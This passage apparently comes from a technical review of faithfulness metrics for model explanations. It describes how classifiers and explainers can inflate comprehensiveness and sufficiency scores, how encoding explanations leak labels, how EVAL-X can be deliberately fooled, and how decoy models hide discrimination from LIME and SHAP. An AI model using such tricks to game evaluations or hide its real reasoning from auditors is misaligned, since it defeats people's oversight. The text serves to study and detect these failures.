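The weights $\alpha$ set how much each term counts. The last term rewards the extractor for picking the words that people marked as evidence. The middle two are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\; \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus R)\big) + m_c$$

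$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\; \ell(R) - \ell(x)\big) + m_s$$

Here $R$ is the set of top-ranked words and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The losses use the correct label because the predicted one keeps changing during training. Each loss is averaged over several sizes of $R$. The margins $m_c$ and $m_s$ stop the classifier from lowering the loss without limit.

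Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the whole text and 0.60 without the top words, and that $m_c$ is 1. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.51, so the comprehensiveness loss is −0.41 + 1 = 0.59. If the classifier learns to output 0.30 without those words, the loss drops to zero and the score improves, although the explanation hasn't changed.

By default, the method's two metric losses change only the classifier. Choosing the top words is a yes-or-no decision, so gradients from these losses can't pass through it to the extractor. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues describe the training as regularising the classifier so that its behaviour matches the extractor's choices. In one version, however, the classifier and extractor share most of their network, so every loss affects both.

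### What happened to scores and accuracy

The next table gives results for classifiers trained on SST, the film-review sentences. The scores are averages over five cut-offs, from 1% to 50% of the words, and three random seeds. The last two columns show the same classifiers' accuracy on Yelp and Amazon reviews, without further training.

| Classifier and explanation | Compr. | Suff. | SST accuracy | Yelp | Amazon |
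|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, integrated gradients (3 steps) | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary, integrated gradients (1,000 steps) | 0.278 | 0.195 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Metric losses, integrated gradients (3 steps) | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% |
| Metric losses, random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Metric losses, words people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% | – | – |
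| No metric losses, separate extractor | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Metric losses, separate extractor | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% | 92.4% | 89.4% |
| Metric losses, shared extractor | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% | 86.6% | 81.8% |

After the training, comprehensiveness for integrated gradients is 0.292, up from 0.119, but the lower score was calculated with only three steps, which approximate integrated gradients very roughly. With 1,000 steps, the ordinary classifier reaches 0.278. Using more steps on the unaltered model therefore achieves about nine tenths of the gain in comprehensiveness and seven tenths of the gain in sufficiency, although it takes more than 200 times as long.

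The results for a separate extractor are closer to Hsia and colleagues' experiment. With or without the metric losses, the extractor learns only to imitate people's markings. Comprehensiveness still rises from 0.142 to 0.319 when the classifier is trained on those losses, so the change must come mainly from the classifier. The classifier may have come to rely more on words that people consider evidence, which would be a real improvement, or it may have learned to react differently to texts with words removed.

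Training on a poor explanation improved comprehensiveness but not sufficiency. A classifier trained to suit the words that people did not mark had a comprehensiveness of 0.242, twice that of three-step integrated gradients on the ordinary classifier, but its sufficiency was much worse. Training on random words produced the same pattern. It seems to be easier to teach a classifier to lose confidence when words are missing than to be confident when given only a few arbitrary words. Using both metrics therefore gives some protection against scores inflated by ordinary training, though the wrapper overcame this protection on BoolQ.

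Combining the losses also matters when the explanation is good. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues trained the shared-extractor version on comprehensiveness alone, and comprehensiveness rose to 0.350 but sufficiency worsened from 0.113 to 0.310.

Accuracy on SST hardly changed, but on Yelp and Amazon some of the trained classifiers did much worse. The one trained with integrated gradients lost an average of 13 points on Amazon, but the standard deviation between seeds was also 13 points, so the average may reflect one or two failed runs. The classifier with a separate extractor kept most of its accuracy.

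Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues also tested the classifiers on tasks they had not been trained on, such as detecting hate speech. With a separate extractor, the F1 score there was only about 10%, while comprehensiveness was 0.167 and sufficiency 0.115, compared with 0.135 and 0.245 for the ordinary classifier. They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks. Explanations can be faithful even when predictions are bad, but a learned tendency to react to missing words would also carry over, and we can't tell from these scores which one did.

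### Later training methods

More recent methods differ in which part of the system they train. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer to imitate explanations from existing methods, after filtering them with ten faithfulness metrics. Later in training, it shifts weight from this imitation loss to one that optimises faithfulness directly. Because both losses train the explainer, they avoid the problem of a classifier adapting to its own test, but the explainer can still learn to exploit the metrics.

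The separation is harder to keep with language models that explain their own answers, because the same network produces both. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs explanations that score better on faithfulness than the model's own and trains the model to produce them. The loss covers only the words of the explanation, but training still changes weights that the model also uses for its predictions. A fair evaluation therefore has to check whether those predictions, and the model's reactions to altered inputs, have changed too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes methods for improving this kind of faithfulness as still limited.

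*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a small classifier so that its integrated gradients match target attributions, most of which come from a larger language model. The loss doesn't include comprehensiveness or sufficiency. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, comprehensiveness rose from 56.7% to 68.2% of the original confidence, and sufficiency improved from 35.9% to 24.0%. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%.

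The classifier never trained on the metrics, so it is less likely to have learned to exploit them. But the comparison is still between two separately trained models, and both scores may have improved only because the new model relies on fewer words.

### Telling a more explainable model from one that has learned the test

In the text with the words "great", "superb" and "plot", the original model is almost as confident with one adjective as with both, so "great" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.05. Suppose training lowers the model's confidence without "great" from 0.90 to 0.50, which raises the score to 0.45. The model may have stopped using "superb" as evidence, or it may have learned to lower its confidence only when a text appears to be missing words.

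Testing the model on a complete review that calls the plot "superb" and never contained the word "great" can distinguish these cases. A model that now ignores "superb" will give the review about 0.50, while one that has learned to spot gaps will still give it 0.90. The first model really has become easier to explain with a single word, but it does worse on such reviews. This could be one reason some of the SST classifiers did badly on Yelp and Amazon.

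The same idea works for highlighted words. An evaluator can change "The acting is great" to "The acting is dull" and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. The wrapper cannot improve the result of this test, because it treats the edited sentence as a whole text and passes it to the original classifier. As with inpainting, the replacement must not restore the same evidence.

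Scoring random rankings is an easier check, provided the evaluator uses the retrained model. If their scores improve as much as the explainer's, the model has probably become more sensitive to missing words in general. The evaluator can also delete a few random words from each text. On Movies, the ordinary classifier's confidence stayed at about 95% when a random tenth of the words was missing, while the wrapped model's fell to 3%, according to Hsia and colleagues' chart. A model that classifies film reviews sensibly would be unlikely to lose that much confidence.

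A random ranking won't reveal a model that has learned to detect only one explainer's choices. To check for this, evaluators can change the removal operator or the cut-off, or try an explainer that wasn't used in training. A model that relies on a few words should show a similar pattern under several of these tests. Removal operators can disagree even on a model that hasn't learned to recognise the test, so a single failure justifies further checks but doesn't prove that the model has learned to do so.

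A model's behaviour on new texts with no words removed can support the claim that it has changed what it relies on. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, accuracy on Banking77 questions with misleading keywords rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. Learning to detect missing words would not explain this gain. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers chose the misleading keywords with the same attribution method that supplied some of the training targets.

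## Explanations that give away the predicted label

Suppose a selector picks a few words or punctuation marks from a film review and passes only those to a classifier. The selector could pick a full stop whenever the review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The classifier would learn this code and predict the label perfectly from a single punctuation mark. Hsia and colleagues use this example to illustrate encoding explanations, whose choice of features gives away the predicted label instead of showing the evidence for it.

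The full stop would have an excellent sufficiency score, because the classifier gives its predicted label a probability close to 1 when the full stop is its only input. But a reader can't learn from it why the review counts as positive.

### How joint training rewards a code

Training the two parts together encourages such codes, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed for two published methods, L2X and INVASE. The training objective of INVASE is, in essence, to maximise

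$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_R) - \lambda\,|R|\big]$$

Here $R$ is the set of selected features, $x_R$ their values, $q$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ a penalty for each selected feature. Like sufficiency, the first term rewards confidence based on the selected features alone. L2X has the same aim but fixes the number of features in advance.

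Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and two words of praise give the correct label a probability of 0.90. The objective is then log 0.90 − 0.10 = −0.21. If the classifier has learned to treat a full stop as "positive" with a probability of 0.99, the objective for the full stop is log 0.99 − 0.05 = −0.06. The full stop scores higher because it is shorter and the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability.

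Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never needs more than one feature per input. The selector has access to the whole input, so it can predict the label and encode it in the choice of feature. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L2X classified images with 96.0% accuracy using one pixel from each. An image has 784 pixels, more than enough to assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits.

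Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, indicates whether to look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant image, and the classifier can infer the value from which image it receives. The image is real evidence, but the explanation omits the troponin value that made it relevant.

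### Can a search do the same with a fixed model?

A search like Zhou and Shah's can't train the model to read tokens as a code for the label, because it never changes the model. A lone full stop would get a good sufficiency score only if the model already happened to make nearly the same prediction from it as from the whole review. Removing one full stop from a review should also barely affect the prediction, so comprehensiveness would be poor.

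However, the search uses the predicted class to select words that favour it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that explanations chosen this way can make a class look more likely than it is on the full input. In their example, a patient's notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital. Leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" raises this to 80%. Sufficiency would be −0.25, an excellent score. Jethani and colleagues recommend explanations that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their original values, so that an increase from 55% to 80% counts as an error.

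A search for sufficiency can pick a word that has nothing to do with the film. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, consider reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Across all reviews, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a bad film than "not great". If the model's confidence on fragments reflects this, "terrible" has the best sufficiency, although it describes the day. If the review had called the movie "good", the search would have picked "good" instead. The choice of "terrible" therefore reveals that the model read the rest of the sentence as negative. Comprehensiveness would help here, since removing "terrible" leaves "not great" in place.

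It does not always help. In another of Puli and colleagues' examples, the input consists of three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c is 0. Assume that the model gives the correct probability for any subset of the bits, so that unfamiliar inputs are not a problem. When all three bits are 1, its confidence in label 1 is 0.90, and choosing a single bit gives these scores:

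| Selected bit | Confidence with only it | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| b | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

For the other inputs too, the best single bit is a whenever c is 1 and b whenever c is 0. The explanation never includes c, but the choice between a and b reveals its value. Someone who sees only that a is 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.70, or 0.90 if they also know how the search selects the bit.

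A full ranking is more informative. When a and b differ, the ranking with the best comp-suff difference puts c second. When a and b agree, it puts c last, which is reasonable because c then doesn't affect the label. So a fixed model rules out arbitrary codes, but a search can still return a short explanation that doesn't show why its features matter.

### An evaluator that can't learn the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues (2021) proposed EVAL-X, a separate model that predicts the true label from the selected features. It is trained on inputs with, on average, half of the features masked at random. Because the random masks carry no information about the label, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which features are masked. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns the probability of each label given the values of any subset of features. Training on masked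 inputs can also make a classifier familiar with them, but this method leaves the classifier being explained unchanged.

An evaluator then compares the accuracy of the system's own classifier with that of EVAL-X on the same selections. If EVAL-X is much less accurate, this suggests encoding. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains a selector alongside a predictor that learns only from random masks. Their control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The table shows their results on MNIST, where a classifier that saw whole images was 97.8% accurate.

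| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X did little better than guessing from the single pixels that L2X selected. REAL-X had an advantage here, because its selector was trained with a predictor that had been trained in the same way as EVAL-X. But the gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is large, and a test with doctors provides more independent support.

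For that test, Jethani and colleagues trained the methods to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones on 5,600 chest X-rays. L2X's classifier was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same selections, close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The rankings show that REAL-X's regions are useful to a doctor, but they don't show whether a particular classifier relied on those regions.

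EVAL-X is much less sensitive to hidden features like troponin. In one synthetic dataset, a single feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected this feature every time and L2X only 24.3% of the time. Yet EVAL-X's accuracy was almost the same for both, at 68.6% and 68.4%.

### Two ways round EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues tested whether EVAL-X can be deliberately fooled. They count an explanation as encoding if the procedure that produces it uses the predicted label and nothing else about the model. They defined a sharp drop as 10%, which in their results appears to mean ten percentage points. Their BERT classifier was 92.5% accurate on the Movies reviews, so EVAL-X's accuracy would have to fall below 82.5% for it to detect encoding.

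Their simpler method counts how often each token occurs in training reviews with each label. For a new review, it takes the classifier's predicted label and selects the tokens in the review that are most typical of that label compared with the other label. The results are averages over five versions of EVAL-X with different random seeds.

| Tokens selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
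| Accuracy of EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

The method goes undetected with ten or more tokens. The margin is narrow at ten, where the results varied by about 5.4 points between seeds. With 100 tokens, EVAL-X was almost as accurate as the classifier was on full reviews.

The other method queries EVAL-X directly. It gets the classifier's label, then searches the review for a token that makes EVAL-X output that label. One token is enough to match the classifier's accuracy.

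To work without direct access to EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of it with different seeds and combined their votes. This worked less consistently. EVAL-X was 84.0% accurate with one token, compared with 89.0% for the system itself, but only 80.0% accurate with ten tokens, compared with 92.5% for the system. With 50 or more tokens, the selections passed again.

### Was EVAL-X wrong about the words?

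Words typical of negative reviews are real evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X is right to predict that label from a selection that includes "awful" and "boring". The rising accuracy in the table fits this reading, because one such token is often weak evidence and 100 are usually strong evidence. A full stop used as a code would not give EVAL-X stronger evidence as more tokens were selected.

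But the method picks only evidence for the label it already has. A long review usually contains words typical of both labels, so a one-sided selection could lead EVAL-X to agree with the classifier even when the classifier is wrong. Selecting words for the opposite label would test this. If EVAL-X then predicted that label just as often, its accuracy would mostly reflect which label the selector chose to support, not the balance of evidence in the review.

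Even if EVAL-X passed this check, its score would not establish faithfulness. The word-counting method does not depend on how the classifier reached its prediction, so two classifiers that give the same label for different reasons would get identical explanations and scores. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X is aimed more at justifying the label than at explaining the model. The attack therefore refutes the claim that EVAL-X reliably detects encoding as they define it, but not the claim that the selected words predict the label.

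The attack that consults EVAL-X is harder to justify, since it selects a token for its effect on the evaluator. Scoring by accuracy is part of the problem. If EVAL-X sees only "the" and gives the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.51, accuracy counts the prediction as fully correct. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of that probability, is −0.67, hardly better than the −0.69 of a coin toss. In Puli and colleagues' simulations, accuracy gave several encoding explanations the same score as the best possible explanation, while log-likelihood scored them lower. However, log-likelihood does not help if EVAL-X has wrongly learned to be confident about a meaningless feature.

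### A formal definition

Puli and colleagues define encoding without asking how anyone produced the explanation. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_R,\ \text{the explainer selected } R) \neq P(y \mid x_R)$$

An explanation gives away the label when the explainer's selection of features provides information about the label beyond what the features' values provide. Suppose every review contains a full stop, half of all reviews are positive, and the explainer selects the full stop only in positive reviews. Seeing a full stop leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.5, but knowing that the explainer selected it raises the probability to 1.

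The definition also explains why the label-frequent tokens are hard to classify by intuition. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "terrible" are negative, but the method selects the word only when an accurate classifier predicts "negative". The word is already evidence of a negative label, and its selection adds further evidence, raising the probability above 80%. LIME or a beam search can have the same effect when they highlight words because those words support the predicted class.

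Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter condition. The probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the selected features, so the selection itself can reveal nothing about the label or the features left out. Suppose an explainer chooses between two features according to the sign of a third, which is pure noise. Puli and colleagues allow this because the noise is unrelated to the label, but Oosterhuis and colleagues rule it out because the choice reveals the sign of the unselected noise feature.

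The stricter condition would be hard for most explainers to satisfy, because they process the full input before ranking its features. Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, reveals features in stages, can't take any back, and bases each decision only on what it has already revealed. Its rule for the first choice must therefore be the same for every input. This design guarantees that nothing leaks, but it also prevents SUWR from going straight to the word "innovative" in a film review.

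### Scoring the leak

Puli and colleagues distinguish weak detectors, which never give their highest possible score to an encoding explanation, from strong detectors, which rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X, scored by log-likelihood, is a weak detector but not a strong one. The guarantee applies to explanations with no size limit, and an explanation restricted to a few features may be unable to reach the highest score. In the example with three bits, the encoding choice between a and b scores −0.44, higher than the −0.69 for always selecting c.

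Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the leak:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \, I$$

$I$ is the average mutual information between the label and whether the explainer made this selection, given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. To estimate it, Puli and colleagues train another model to predict the explainer's selections, with and without the label as an input.

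They tested the score on images made of four patches, two coloured and two with a cat or dog. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. The table also includes Hooker and colleagues' approach, which trains a new model without the selected features. Higher values are better for every score in the table.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | New model without the features | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
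|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that determines the label | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that determines the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of the coloured patches, chosen by the predicted label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

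Only STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding explanations last. When REAL-X had to select one patch, it showed only the animal that determined the label, for every image in the dataset. So a method designed to prevent encoding can still produce explanations that count as encoding under the later definition.

Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to classify each review and list the words it had used. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation should reach with two equally common labels. However, the prompt asked for both "as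 few words as possible" and all the words the model had looked at, and these instructions conflict.

STRIPE-X is guaranteed to be a strong detector only if $\alpha$ is large enough, and weaker leaks require a larger $\alpha$. Puli and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20. With two equally common labels, this value guarantees that an explanation's score falls below −0.69 only if its leak is at least 0.69/20, or about 0.035. A larger $\alpha$ would detect smaller leaks but would also magnify errors in estimating $I$.

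An explanation that always shows the lower animal never encodes, so strong detection also requires it to rank above one that shows the animal that determined the label but omits the colour. Yet the second explanation is often more useful to someone who wants to know what the model relied on in a particular image. A high STRIPE-X score means that the selected features predict the label without help from the selection. An evaluator can apply the score to a model instead of the data by replacing the true labels with the model's predictions, but it still doesn't show which features the model used to make them.

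The leak is also hard to estimate for ordinary text, because the evaluator needs many inputs for which the explainer selected the same positions. Puli and colleagues used reviews that followed a fixed template, and even then they kept only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of 10,000 reviews. In natural reviews of different lengths, a beam search might rarely select the same positions twice.

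## What an evaluation can still show when its metric can be optimised

A stricter metric such as STRIPE-X can close a known loophole, but some explanation will score best on it too. Zhou and Shah generalise this point as the definition-evaluation duality. Researchers normally treat LIME or integrated gradients as a definition of an explanation, and comprehensiveness or sufficiency as a way to evaluate one, but Zhou and Shah argue that any of these can serve as either.

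### Every metric defines an explainer, and every explainer a metric

Turning a metric into an explainer takes a search for the best-scoring explanation. Turning an explainer into a metric is easier. If $d(x)$ is the explainer's attribution for the input $x$, the metric can measure how close another attribution $e$ comes to it:

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x)\rVert$$

The highest possible score is 0, and the explainer itself always gets it. If LIME supplies $d(x)$, LIME wins.

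Nobody would accept this as evidence for LIME, because using the metric assumes what it is supposed to test. The same circularity affects occlusion's perfect deletion correlation and, to a large extent, the beam search's lead on the comp-suff difference. In each case, we need an independent reason to believe that the metric measures faithfulness.

Madsen and colleagues describe early studies that used explainers as metrics by comparing attributions from attention, gradients and occlusion. The researchers reasoned that two explainers would be unlikely to agree unless both were faithful. They found little agreement, but one of the explainers could still have been right, so disagreement alone does not show which to reject.

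Some removal metrics also favour a particular explainer, though less visibly. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) that evaluators can choose how to alter the input so that the metric reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly and gives that explainer a perfect score.

Some metrics are better than others despite the duality. Comprehensiveness at least depends on what the model does. A metric could instead measure an attribution's distance from one that always gives full credit to the first word. That metric would also have a best explanation, but it would be the same for every model, so the score could not measure faithfulness.

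A metric also shows how explanations other than the highest-scoring one compare. In the text with the words "great" (g), "superb" (s) and "plot" (p), the rankings g, s, p and s, g, p share the highest comp-suff difference, 0.1125. Suppose an evaluator instead scores the words in each ranking 3, 2 and 1, in order, and measures the Euclidean distance from g, s, p. Then s, g, p and g, p, s are both $\sqrt{2}$ away, even though s, g, p ties for the highest comp-suff difference and g, p, s has a difference of 0.

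Zhou and Shah want researchers to study notions of feature importance directly, whether they serve as definitions or evaluations. They ask whether some notions are inherently better than others and how to measure the similarity between two notions. They say these questions are still unanswered because nobody has formalised them.

### What hidden information adds

Accuracy also has an optimum, reached by a classifier that always outputs the correct label. It remains a useful measure because the classifier has no access to the test labels, so to get them right it must have learned something that carries over to new data. But an explainer can compute the comprehensiveness of an explanation before outputting it, so a high score may show only that it searched well.

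Zhou and Shah's tests with planted words again use information that the explainer lacks, namely which words they planted. However, an explainer's developer may know how the test works. If planted sentences always appear at the beginning or end of a review, an explainer that favours those positions will do well for the wrong reason.

Tests with planted evidence also cover only the mechanisms that researchers can make a model learn. They can plant a word or a sentence, but planting the mixture of weak cues that a classifier picks up from real reviews would be much harder. Madsen and colleagues note that an earlier study with planted evidence found that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. An explainer that succeeds on the altered data may therefore fail on the model that someone wants to explain.

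Feature attributions can't express some mechanisms. In the asymmetric tests, reviews with label 0 contained no planted words, so the model had to recognise them by the absence of those words. Zhou and Shah left these reviews out of the scoring because an attribution can score only words that are present.

Evaluators can hide information without planting anything by keeping the test inputs secret. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studies language models' explanations of their own answers. Five other models read an explanation and predict how the explained model will respond to a changed input, and the paper classes the explanation as highly misleading if all five are wrong. An explainer that knew the changed inputs in advance could run the model on them and include the answers in its explanation. For feature attributions, evaluators could similarly withhold the removal operator or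 the replacement words until the search has finished.

### Three positions on optimising the score

The main papers on optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different advice:

| | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Shah | Use the search-based explainer | It scores best on the two metrics and does about as well as other explainers on most other tests |
| Hsia and colleagues | Do not use the metrics as benchmarks | A developer can raise the scores without improving the explanations |
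| Hase and colleagues | Optimise the metrics on models trained on reduced inputs | Those models have learned from data how to respond to missing words |

Hsia and colleagues do not object to optimisation itself. They argue that a benchmark exists to encourage people to seek the best score within the rules, and that on a good benchmark this leads to useful progress. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't capture everything people want from an image classifier, but improving it required real advances in computer vision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this standard because a wrapper can raise them while the explanations stay the same.

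The comparison with ImageNet leaves out the fact that a classifier can't see the labels of the test images, which may be why better scores required better classifiers. If so, improving the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency may not be enough, because an explainer could still compute the new score. Hsia and colleagues are nevertheless open to better metrics, and point out that researchers proposed and criticised many definitions of privacy before they arrived at the mathematically rigorous definition called differential privacy.

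Hsia and colleagues answer a partly different question from Zhou and Shah. A researcher can reject the metrics for a competition in which entrants can change the model and still use them to compare rankings for a single unaltered classifier.

They do disagree about how much a better score on that classifier is worth. Zhou and Shah think their tests justify recommending the search to practitioners. Hsia and colleagues say that even if the problem of unfamiliar inputs were solved, researchers would still lack a positive argument that removal metrics are useful.

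So they also disagree with Hase and colleagues, who think researchers "should be comfortable optimizing" the metrics once a model has trained on reduced inputs. Even after that training, a model that gives sensible outputs for fragments could rely on other words when given the whole text. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed may still have some influence after the training, and that people should trust an explanation only as far as the evidence for its faithfulness allows.

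Zhou and Shah differ from Hase and colleagues over ordinary models. Zhou and Shah used deletion because it was popular and treated the choice of removal operator as a separate problem. Madsen and colleagues combine the two approaches by making masked texts familiar to the model, then running a beam search for the best order in which to mask the words. They warn that a model may have no faithful explanation even if faithfulness can be measured on it. A beam search returns a ranking even when the model has no faithful explanation, so its users also need to check whether the best score it found is good.

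### Telling apart models that predict alike

Rawal and colleagues point out that models can make similar predictions for different reasons. They argue that an evaluation should favour different explanations when models use different mechanisms. Models that work the same way on real data should get the same explanation, even if they react differently to artificial inputs.

Their metric for tables of data, AXE, never alters an input. To score an explanation of one prediction, it takes these steps:

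1. Select the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar rows in the dataset.
3. Use the model's predictions for those rows to guess its prediction for the original row.

The AXE score is the share of correct guesses over the dataset. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models that discriminate by sex or race on real data but use an irrelevant decoy feature on artificial inputs like those LIME or SHAP creates. LIME and SHAP therefore tend to attribute the models' predictions to the decoy, which hides the discrimination.

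The researchers made ten such models from three datasets on credit and criminal justice. They wrote explanations by hand that put either the protected feature or another one first, then checked whether the correct explanation scored higher than the decoys. They compared AXE with PGI, the average change in the output when the most important features are disturbed, and PGU, the same average for the unimportant features. PGI and PGU closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows scores for a credit model built to fool LIME, with the sign of PGU reversed so that higher is better for all three metrics.

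| Metric | Score for the protected feature | Score for the decoy | Failures on ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 | 3 |
| PGU | −0.486 | −0.536 | 7 |
| AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0 |

The failures of PGI are a problem for anyone who optimises a similar metric, because on this credit model a search for the highest PGI would tend to choose the decoy. The count of three also leaves out explanations that name an unrelated feature. On five of the ten models, either a decoy or these unrelated features had a higher average PGI than the protected feature. Zhou and Shah themselves advise people to study, before deployment, whether a model's discrimination can be hidden from their explainer.

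The wrapper that recognises reduced texts would not affect AXE either, provided it does not change any predictions on complete inputs. But an explainer with access to the dataset and the model's predictions can compute the AXE score and search for the features that score highest.

Such a search could succeed even with features that are pure noise. Suppose half of a model's predictions are positive and ten columns of the table contain only noise. For any given row, the rows most similar to it on one of these columns have about an even chance of leading to the correct guess. If these chances are independent, then for 99.9% of rows ($1 - 1/2^{10}$), a search through all ten columns will find at least one that leads to the correct guess. Rawal and colleagues' experiment does not cover this problem, because they fixed the explanations in advance.

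AXE also can't distinguish models that agree on every row. If one model uses income and another uses postcode, but both make the same predictions on the dataset, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Removing one of the columns would reveal the difference, but it would also produce the artificial inputs that AXE avoids. To tell the models apart without such inputs, evaluators need real cases in which income and postcode point to different predictions.

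### What people make of explanations

Human judgements provide hidden information too, since an explainer has no access to people's ratings of its output when it produces an explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements for a model that estimates the probability that a football shot will result in a goal. They trained it on 21,337 shots and used SHAP to explain its predictions for another 1,050.

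Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed with it. The researchers recruited 175 participants and kept the responses of 149, excluding, among others, those who failed an attention check or gave every explanation the same rating. They also dropped explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly. Explanations with an average rating below 3 counted as low quality. Participants found an average of 1.8 wrongly scored features in each low-quality explanation and 0.7 in each of the others.

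Stradiotti and colleagues then trained a system called REX to predict which explanations people would consider good. It uses the attribution scores together with measures of faithfulness and stability, which is how much explanations of the same prediction vary. Given one good and one bad explanation, REX ranked the good one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A competing method that also learns from human ratings reached 53%, and ranking explanations by the model's confidence in its prediction reached 46%.

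The researchers used simulated judgements to compare REX with single metrics. On a sleep dataset, faithfulness alone reached 67%, simulated human feedback alone 76%, and REX 77%. Faithfulness had some built-in advantage because the researchers had labelled the least faithful tenth of the explanations as low quality.

The football ratings mostly measure plausibility. A person who knows football can judge whether the distance to the goal should raise the chance of scoring, but not whether the model used it that way.

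Ratings may not separate good explanations from random ones very well. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages with the help of a model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated the best heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model.

Zhou and Shah propose judging a new explanation by whether it measurably helps people do something, compared with no explanation or an existing one. For example, it might help developers find a misleading pattern in the data, auditors check fairness, or users make decisions. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these.

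Faithfulness scores may be a poor guide to such benefits. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a study that compared image explainers' faithfulness scores with how useful their explanations were to people. The correlation varied by task and was negative on two datasets, one of huskies and wolves and one of leaves. On ImageNet, where the task was to predict the model's failures, no explainer beat the baseline.

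None of these studies tested metric-optimal explanations, and there appears to be no published study of whether such explanations help people find a model's faults. Researchers could run one by training classifiers with known faults and giving different groups of people explanations from a beam search, LIME or a random ranking, with one group given no explanation. They would score each method by the share of people who found each fault, which the search could not compute in advance. This score would still measure usefulness, which can differ from faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation marks shows.

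### Reporting the scores

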